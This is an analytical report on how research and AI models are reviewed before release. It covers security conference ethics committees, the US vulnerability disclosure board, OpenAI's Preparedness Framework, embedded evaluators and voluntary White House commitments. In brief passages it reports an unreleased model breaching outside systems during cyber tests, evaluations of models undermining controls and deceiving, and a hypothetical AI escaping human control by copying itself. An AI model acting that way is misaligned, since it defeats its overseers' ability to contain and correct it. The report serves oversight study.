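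A random sample of unflagged submissions would also let the conference estimate roughly how many serious problems its reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers flag 50 of 1,000 submissions, and the ethics committee reads a random 95 of the other 950 and finds serious problems in two. The best guess would then be that about 20 of the 950 have serious problems. This estimate would be very uncertain, but the chairs have none without a sample.

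Mandatory ethics sections address the same problem by requiring all authors to write about ethics. One interviewee said that the worst problems tend to occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Those authors would leave the section out if it were required only for papers with ethical issues. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect on their research.

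The rule is nonetheless unpopular. One programme chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated it, mainly because of the automatic rejections. Six interviewees thought some work, such as certain studies in cryptography, needs no long discussion. Two junior researchers described copying phrases from other papers, and some authors had a language model write the section. A reviewer learns nothing about the hazard from a page of stock phrases and may be reassured by it.

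The review form affects what reaches the committee. Hantke and colleagues collected 37 forms, the earliest from 2019, and asked interviewees what a good one would contain. The interviewees wanted space to explain a concern in words (4.55 for comments inside the committee) much more than a numerical ethics score (2.55). They also favoured making the ethics fields compulsory (4.30), as long as reviewers could answer that they had no concern. Unlike a score, a written comment can also show whether a paper needs a lawyer or a hardware specialist, which helps the committee assign it to the right member.

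The committees are also limited because they see only finished research. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee earlier, but at least four senior ones thought there were too few people to make that work. Two senior interviewees said one such advice service had already closed for lack of interest, though the researchers who most needed the advice may not have known to ask for it.

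### Different answers to the same question

One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. This single recollection doesn't show how often this happens, and it includes no details of the paper or of any changes the authors made in between. It does illustrate how little one conference can do alone, since rejecting an attack paper only delays it if it comes out elsewhere a few months later.

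The interviewees rated the idea of a single committee for all four conferences 4.00, but had doubts about putting it into practice because the conferences have separate managements and tight timetables, and it would be hard to find enough people. Some preferred a shared body that would set principles and leave individual cases to each conference. Hantke and colleagues also favour this approach and have started a public wiki where researchers can discuss common rules. Half of the interviewees complained that guidelines change from year to year even within a single conference.

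Ramulu and colleagues (2025) found similar inconsistency in a larger study. They reviewed all 1,154 papers published at the top security conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers, including reviewers, ethics committee members and programme chairs. The interviewees strongly wanted to do ethical research, but differed in the values they considered, how they made decisions and what they decided. In the papers, authors often reported approval from an ethics board, protection of participants or disclosure to a manufacturer, but seldom weighed the harms of the work against its benefits.

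That last gap matters most for release decisions, because an author can get board approval, notify the manufacturer and still publish a tool that helps attackers more than it helps defenders. But Ramulu and colleagues read published papers, so authors and reviewers could have weighed the harms carefully in discussions that were not published.

### The government's board on software flaws

When a US intelligence agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about (a *zero-day*), it can use the flaw to break into an opponent's computers. If it tells the maker instead, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including the opponent. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* is the government's procedure for deciding which to do. "Equities" means different agencies' interests in the decision.

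The White House published the charter for the current version in November 2017. It made public who sits on the Equities Review Board, which has representatives of ten bodies:

- the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense (now also called War) and Commerce
- the Central Intelligence Agency.

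The Justice Department's representatives include the FBI, and the Defense Department's include the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks into foreign systems and helps protect American ones. Other agencies can join the discussion when they have a stake in a particular flaw. In a post about the charter, the White House stressed that participants include agencies with protective missions and departments with broader interests, such as State and Commerce.

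The board considers four groups of questions. The defensive questions resemble those a conference committee might ask: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. The other three groups cover the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, the effect on relations with industry if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public, and the effect on relations with other countries.

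Under the charter, a case goes through these steps:

1. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies. Any that claim an interest have five business days to agree or disagree.
3. If they disagree, specialists from the agencies involved try to settle the matter among themselves.
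4. If they can't, the board takes up the case. It tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes.
5. An agency with a stake in the case can contest the vote, which sends the dispute up to the National Security Council's committees.

If the board votes to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until it discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public or something else removes the danger. The charter also allows compromises, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw to them, or secretly informing allied governments.

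This board has much more power than a conference ethics committee because it makes decisions, while the committee only makes recommendations. Its charter also includes a rule for what happens when members disagree. The annual review is unusual too, since a conference has no regular way to check whether its reasons for rejecting a paper still apply.

The member agencies have a range of interests. The Commerce Department has reason to worry about American software companies, and the Treasury about banks, so at least one member will probably argue for disclosure. But every member works for the federal government, and the charter selects agencies by their interests rather than by discipline. It doesn't require a member who maintains software or runs a hospital's computers. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists private-sector representation among the reforms that critics have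 demanded, along with shorter periods of secrecy and more frequent reviews. A software company's representative would learn about flaws in competitors' products, so a retired engineer with a security clearance might be easier to accept.

### What the public learns

The charter is public, but the individual decisions are secret. Congress requires a yearly report. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is only a few sentences long. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. It first considered 29 of them that year, and the other 10 were cases from earlier years that it reconsidered.

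Those ten cases are modest evidence that the repeated reviews have some effect, because about a quarter of the disclosures involved flaws that had already been through the process. It isn't clear whether the board had become more worried about these flaws or the flaws had just stopped being useful.

The 39 disclosures don't show whether the board leans towards disclosure, because the unclassified appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept. The board disclosed most of the flaws it considered if there were 45, but few if there were 400. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the classified version for the congressional intelligence committees must include the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they found but excluded from review. The second figure matters because loopholes let agencies keep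 some flaws from the board. This is another referral problem, but here the people deciding what to refer may have a reason to keep the flaw secret.

ODNI also reports that it does not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Disclosing a flaw protects people only if someone fixes it, and may help attackers if the details spread. Without this figure, the board can't easily learn from its decisions. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) had already criticised the process for too little accountability and transparency.

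### Whether the board still works this way

The process still exists in some form. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) treats it as current and argues that it has to change because AI is about to uncover large numbers of software flaws. Officials may no longer follow the 2017 charter in every detail. The charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator the director of the process, but the Trump administration abolished that post in 2018 (*It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*). The charter allows for an equivalent successor, and Congress later created a National Cyber Director, but it is unclear from the public record who runs the board today.

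A newer federal body may also affect the board's work. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury and other agencies to create a clearinghouse that uses AI models to find software flaws faster and share information about fixing them. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government gains less from keeping a flaw secret if defenders and attackers independently find it sooner. The charter normally sets a year between reviews, but a flaw that the board could once have expected to stay hidden for years might now need another review within weeks.

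## How AI companies review research and models before release

An AI company that trains a model to find software flaws may have three things to release, each with a different risk. If it publishes a paper on how it trained the model, a rival could copy the method and leave out the safeguards. If it lets customers use the model, or lets anyone download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), someone could use the model to attack a bank. If it reports the flaws the model found in other people's software, such as a hospital's patient records system, a criminal could exploit them before anyone fixes them.

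Companies often decide separately whether to release a model and whether to publish research. OpenAI's main safety policy and the US commitments of 2026 both deal with models, so a company can put a model through several rounds of review and publish the paper about it after a much simpler check.

### Papers

A company's own review may be the only one a paper gets before release, since researchers can post results online without going through a journal. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies and academic groups, reports that some companies had set up internal reviews but rarely made the details public. Google had described its process in outline. It was often unclear how far reviewers considered downstream effects, or when in a project they met.

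Secrecy also makes a company's motives hard to judge. A company might cut a method from a paper to keep it from attackers or from competitors, and the Partnership on AI conceded that outsiders have trouble telling which.

An outside biosecurity nonprofit helps Microsoft check who gets the sensitive material from its paper on AI and biosecurity. This is a different job from advising on whether to publish the paper.

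The Partnership on AI made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report how much their work adds, what others might do with it and how much computing it took. They should also make a habit of discussing downstream effects with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review those effects earlier in a project, and should praise staff who point out possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about downstream effects. They should also set up a separate review for papers that might be dangerous.

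The computing figure helps a panel estimate who could repeat the work. Most criminals could use a method that runs on a laptop, but not one that needs a warehouse of chips.

A cross-domain panel with "a diverse, multidisciplinary set of experts" would carry out the separate review. It would look for a way to publish, in some form, papers that reviewers had flagged as risky but that were otherwise good enough to accept. The panel might redact a method, release the work in stages or limit the code to people it had vetted.

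Keeping this panel apart from peer review is meant to avoid discouraging authors from disclosing risks. If a conference rejects a paper because its author honestly listed five ways that criminals could use a flaw-finding method, the next author will list none. The Partnership on AI therefore wanted peer reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risks, and other people, who would not rely on the author's list alone, to decide whether to publish. This seems sensible, but it only partly solves the problem because the panel may still scrutinize a frank author and overlook a vague one.

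Finding panel members would also be difficult. AI conferences were already short of reviewers in 2021, and experts from other fields might have no employer willing to pay for their time. The Partnership on AI suggested a shared database of experts. It also encouraged AI researchers to consider an advisory body like NSABB, the US biosecurity board, though it doubted that people would always follow the body's advice.

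### A committee modelled on biosafety

Jordan (2019), then at Virginia Tech, set out a formal design for an AI review committee in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*. Jordan compared the committees that review research on people, on animals and on modified organisms, and thought the last kind, the institutional biosafety committee, was the best model for AI because it had dealt with a young science whose risks were uncertain and matched the amount of scrutiny to the danger.

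Each institution would have a committee that reviewed projects before they began. Researchers would describe the system they planned to build, its likely risks and benefits, its network access and how they would share the results. They would also declare any possible dual use. The committee would then place the project in one of four risk groups:

| Risk group | Expected effect | Jordan's example |
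|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to human decision-making or to human or animal welfare | Software that adjusts a game to the player |
| 2 | Limited interference if nobody takes preventive steps in time | A diagnostic tool that leaves doctors worse at diagnosis without it |
| 3 | Significant interference, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | An AI that forms emotional bonds with people |
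| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a long way off | A superintelligent system that escapes human control by copying itself |

The local committee could handle most projects in the lower groups. Projects in the top two groups would generally also go to a federal committee, and Jordan preferred that it review dual-use and defence work as well.

These groups suit downstream effects such as a tool making doctors less skilled, but a model that finds software flaws is harder to place because the main danger is criminal misuse. Jordan's separate dual-use rules would have to cover that case.

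The proposed committee would have at least seven human members representing expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member with no tie to the institution. Jordan specified "human" because one member would speak for AI systems as they became more capable, and AI might eventually help with the reviews. The committee would work with the institution's other review boards, so it could ask the biosafety committee about a biology model. But the membership rule is narrow. An institution could meet it with six programmers and one community member, who might ask good questions without knowing how people misuse pathogens or software.

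Little of what companies do now can confidently be credited to either proposal. OpenAI uses graded danger levels, as Jordan wanted, and lists restricted access among its possible safeguards, as the Partnership on AI did. But its policy cites documents from Anthropic and Meta as influences and mentions neither proposal. It also lacks the committee with outside members that both proposals called for. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had already asked authors for broader impact statements in 2020, before the Partnership on AI published its recommendations.

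### How OpenAI reviews a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who reviews a model, who decides and who can overturn the decision. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to some AI agents that only its staff use. A major change to an existing model, such as releasing its weights, can also require a new review. People who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI can't undo the release. When it plans to release weights, OpenAI therefore expects its testers to try retraining the model.

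Under the framework, the flaw-finding model would go through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by human experts.
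3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how someone could cause severe harm with it, which safeguards would prevent this and how much risk would remain.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive chooses, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

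OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

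The thresholds are meant to cover only *severe harm*, which under OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that helped stalkers find their victims would probably not qualify. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules and other policies. These limits affect which experts the advisory group needs, because a sociologist might notice a serious harm that the framework doesn't require the group to consider.

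The group must also consider what other companies have released. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after confirming the release and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The mock panels on AI publication also asked what withholding achieves when others are close behind, a question that requires knowledge of both the market and the model.

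OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026 it said it was preparing a new version after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it improved its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The break-in happened before release, so a panel that met only when OpenAI was ready to release the model would have met too late to prevent it.

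On 1 September, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had become its first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards.

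### Who advises OpenAI and who decides

OpenAI's framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to include a biologist, a criminologist or anyone from outside the company. OpenAI describes the group as "cross-functional" and as having a diversity of perspectives, but its members could come from research, product and security and still all have trained in computer science, so it is not necessarily a cross-domain panel.

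OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A lone biologist in the group could object to a release and be overruled. The chief executive can also act without the group's participation, so the members can't block a release by refusing to give advice.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
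|---|---|---|---|
| Members' disciplines | Framework does not specify | Framework does not specify | Framework does not specify |
| Outsiders | No seat required; the group may ask outside experts for opinions | None required | Framework does not specify |
| When it acts | Before each release the framework covers | After the group's advice, or without it | When it chooses to review a decision |
| Power over release | Advises | Decides | Can delay a release; the full board can reverse a decision |
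| What the public learns | No promise to publish its advice, though staff can ask for a summary | Test results and reasons for major releases, sometimes redacted | Framework does not specify |

The committee can delay a release, according to an update OpenAI (2025) wrote for an AI summit in Paris. Its members also have an unusual legal duty. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This duty gives directors a reason to delay a profitable model but doesn't help them judge whether the model is dangerous.

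The advisory group can still draw on knowledge from other fields. Domain experts write the biological weapons tests, which cover the process from the first idea to the release of an agent. The group can also request an independent opinion, which OpenAI notes may come from people who are not AI experts. This could matter for the biology threshold, since someone who has taught beginners in a laboratory knows where they get stuck. But the group decides whether to ask, and it has little reason to call a biologist if none of its members sees a biological problem. Tests written in advance can also cover only the hazards their designers thought of.

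OpenAI also planned a more regular source of advice on cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). The Frontier Risk Council would be an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders who worked closely with the company's teams. People who protect real networks could judge better than most machine-learning researchers how an attacker would use a model that finds security flaws. The council would start with only cybersecurity specialists, who would be of little help in reviewing a biology model.

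Other AI companies have procedures that partly resemble OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff write two reports, one on abilities and one on safeguards, that parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework when choosing which dangers to track. The companies may still have different kinds of reviewers. At any of them, a machine-learning safety team would be a single-domain reviewer for a machine-learning paper, even if it was independent of the product team.

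### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators examine how they train, test and use models, with access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic made the pledge first and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

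Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

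The terms give Apollo Research some independence. According to its own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but cannot ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so.

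Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but that the access falls short of what Altman promised. He is pleased that the assessments are happening at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them.

The larger limitation, as far as cross-domain review is concerned, is that the assessors come from the same field as the people they assess. They specialise in how AI models behave and how to test them. They may well find problems that OpenAI's staff missed or preferred not to mention, but that would be evidence that independent review helps, not that mixing disciplines does. Their first assignments also concentrate on what a model might do by itself during training and internal use, so somebody else would have to consider how a poisoner or fraudster might use it after release.

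### Flaws in other people's systems

Reviewing the flaw-finding model doesn't settle what to do about a vulnerability it finds in hospital software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no procedure for such findings, and its rules on vulnerabilities concern those in the company's own systems.

A company can instead use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, as security conferences expect authors to do, and tell the software's maker about a flaw before publishing it. The company usually still decides when to publish, but the maker can tell it how long the fix will take. Here too, people from different fields would know different things. A security engineer can judge how easily an attacker could use the flaw, and hospital staff know whether they can shut down their records system for an evening to install an update.

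A company's decision about disclosing the flaws a model finds can affect its decision about releasing the model. If trusted defenders get the model before everyone else, they can find and fix some flaws first. The people who review the model therefore need to know how quickly makers are fixing the flaws it has already found. If separate teams handle disclosures and releases, someone has to pass this information to the release team.

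### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Microsoft did not sign. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

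The accord set no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
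| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

An auditor could make a company's promises more credible. For instance, if OpenAI's rules require a Safeguards Report before a release, an auditor could check that staff wrote one and that the advisory group read it before advising. But Stan points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

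None of the five commitments in the table specifies which disciplines the team, the auditor or the board committee should include. A company could meet them all with only machine-learning researchers and accountants, or it could use the accord as an occasion to hire a biologist.

The commitments cover models and a company's internal controls, not research papers. A company could meet every deadline and still publish a paper on how to train a dangerous model, or findings about other people's software, without consulting anyone outside the company. An auditor checking the controls on a model might notice a risky manuscript, but the listed commitments don't require anyone to check for one.

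President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would be large enough to include specialists in biology, security and law enforcement, as the new federal panel for life-science research is required to do.

Some legal requirements apply alongside these promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets California's law on frontier AI and a European code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and how the company takes advice from outside experts. It includes manipulation even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so a legal requirement can bring back a hazard that a company's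 main review leaves out.

### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, also tests some models before public release. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center's partnerships with companies build on Biden-era agreements that officials have since renegotiated, according to CGTN (2026). Microsoft therefore faces some outside testing even though it did not sign the accord.

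Government testers could add a security perspective that a company's own review lacks, because they may know things its staff do not, such as which groups are trying to obtain a weapon. As with the accord, though, they examine the model and would not normally see the paper that explains how the company built it.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Companies may therefore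 have good reason to agree to government testing even though they are free to refuse, and the officials who review a model can have more influence over its release than their formally advisory role suggests.

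## Who appoints the panel and what its members stand to lose

Whoever sets up a review panel usually has a stake in its decisions. A funding agency wants its grants to lead to useful publications, and an AI company wants to sell its models. Panel members have careers and reputations to protect, and authors usually want to publish. These interests can bias a panel towards release or against it, whatever its mix of disciplines.

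### A funder that runs the panel

NIH commissioned and funded the bird flu research that NSABB reviewed in 2011 and 2012. It also managed the board and funded scientists who sat on it. Some observers thought members might hesitate to vote against publication for fear of offending their funder, according to Nature's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind." He said he had followed his conscience, which favoured publishing both papers. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases and was a non-voting member, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous".

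Any pressure from NIH would probably have favoured publication, since it is awkward for an agency to fund research and then call it too dangerous to publish. But the votes don't show that this pressure decided the outcome. In November 2011, the board recommended removing methods and data from both papers, even though NIH had funded the work. It reversed itself the next March after receiving new information, and six members still voted against publishing one of the papers.

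A funder can influence a panel by choosing what its members hear, even without threatening anybody's grant. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that this had happened at the March meeting, but the board's director disagreed.

The federal review body in the July 2026 policy has a similar weakness, because funding agencies set it up. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but if a federal grant counted as a conflict, it would be hard to find active microbiologists to serve.

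### A company that chooses its reviewers

AI companies choose the outside evaluators who work in their offices, and sometimes pay them. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty and conceded in the announcement that evaluation should not work this way, according to coverage linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

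That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which might protect secrets but would make the evaluators more dependent on a single client.

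Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. Firms that are still getting to know its models must let Anthropic review and approve their reports. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It usually removes secret details, but evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Stan adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices, but it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

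The worry about secrets is reasonable, but it is hard to separate from a wish to avoid bad publicity. A person who knew about earlier dealings told Reuters that outsiders can need some of the same information a company considers a trade secret to judge a model's risk. None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding to keep a client.

### Google's outside council

In 2019 Google appointed a much broader panel of eight outsiders, including a behavioural economist, a mathematician, a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), they were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition.

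Google announced the council on 26 March and ended it on 4 April. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week of the announcement, one person had declined to serve and Google staff had petitioned against another, James. Critics considered James's views contrary to Google's stated values. Alessandro Acquisti, the economist who declined, said the council was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work", according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

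The council ended before anyone could tell whether such a mixed group would have found hazards that Google's staff missed. Still, it showed that outside members risk their reputations by joining, and that an organization can lose its panel by choosing members its own staff won't accept.

### Lopsided blame

If a panel approves a paper and someone uses the method to hurt people, reporters may name whoever approved it. If the panel wrongly holds the paper back, some patients may go without a treatment the paper would have led to, but neither they nor reporters are likely to find out. A cautious member therefore has a personal reason to hold back work even when releasing it would be better for the public.

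An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose publishing a method would bring benefits of 5 units, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 1,000 units. The expected harm is 1 unit, so publication is clearly better. But a member who feels all the blame for the harm and only a tenth of the lost benefit will compare 1 with 0.5 and vote to hold the paper back. With these numbers, the vote changes once the member feels less than a fifth of the lost benefit.

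The evidence from real panels is anecdotal, and some of it points the other way. Paul Keim, NSABB's acting chair when it recommended redacting the bird flu papers, had some regrets about its 2005 recommendation to publish two papers on the 1918 flu virus. But he told Nature that the redaction idea was "universally panned". The investigators hated it, as did the scientists who would not get the data and the officials who had to work out how to share it. People could see the drawbacks of withholding in this case because the research was already famous. If a panel quietly held back a paper by an unknown doctoral student, perhaps only the student would complain.

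Members can instead face pressure to approve a release when the host profits from it. An employee who delays a company's new model upsets managers immediately, while the harm the delay might prevent is uncertain and may be years away. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so a member who often objects could worry about reappointment. That is an inference from the rules, not a documented case.

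A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows why staff might hesitate to object. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers said their dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns or working with independent experts. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is right, because colleagues may not know exactly what the rules allow.

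Staff at Google DeepMind in London objected to agreements that bar them from disparaging the company. Many had signed the agreements as a condition of employment, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting. It is unclear whether Google could or would enforce the agreements, but one employee thought their purpose was "to basically intimidate people". An internal reviewer who lost an argument about a dangerous release might therefore be afraid to tell anyone outside the company.

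### Time and colleagues

Reviewing also takes members' time. NSABB's members and advisers exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls over the two bird flu papers before making their first recommendation. Security conferences rely on volunteers, and the chairs and researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that ethics committees take people away from ordinary reviewing. One said, "we already struggle a lot to get enough reviewers".

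This workload probably favours release, because a reviewer who flags a paper has to explain the concern and perhaps join a discussion, while one who leaves the box empty can move on to the next paper. The interviews don't show how often tiredness keeps reviewers silent.

Reviewers may also have to work with the authors later, or ask them for a job. Anonymous comments help protect these relationships, though in a small field an author may guess who wrote them. A private channel to the committee offers more protection. One programme chair wanted such a channel because reviewers are sometimes unsure whether they have found a violation and don't want to accuse the authors yet. However, authors can't correct misunderstandings in comments they don't see.

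### Companies that hold papers back

A company may want to release a model but withhold a paper about the model's faults. In 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on research papers. It asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as facial analysis, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

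The review's members came from different domains, but the lawyers and publicists among them had a duty to protect Google, so they brought the company's interests along with their expertise.

A draft paper on recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The published version instead said that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and varied content.

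Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks and Google published the paper. One author, Nicholas Carlini, later told hundreds of colleagues that lawyers had also required wording changes, such as replacing "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

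Google declined to comment on the first report. It denied Carlini's claim that lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said it had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were inaccurate. Correcting legal terms is a good reason to involve a lawyer. It could explain removing a word like "breach", but is a less convincing explanation for replacing "concerns".

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing work to reduce them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through Google's sensitive-topics review.

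Dean told staff in February 2021 that the review "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules and a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reported that the company had changed the process "to increase consistency and transparency".

DeepMind, also owned by Google, had a committee that reviewed projects and papers every two weeks, and its members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and policy staff (DeepMind, 2022). In 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting a different kind of vetting there (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Authors reportedly needed several approvals, and the company could hold back for six months any generative AI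 paper it considered strategic.

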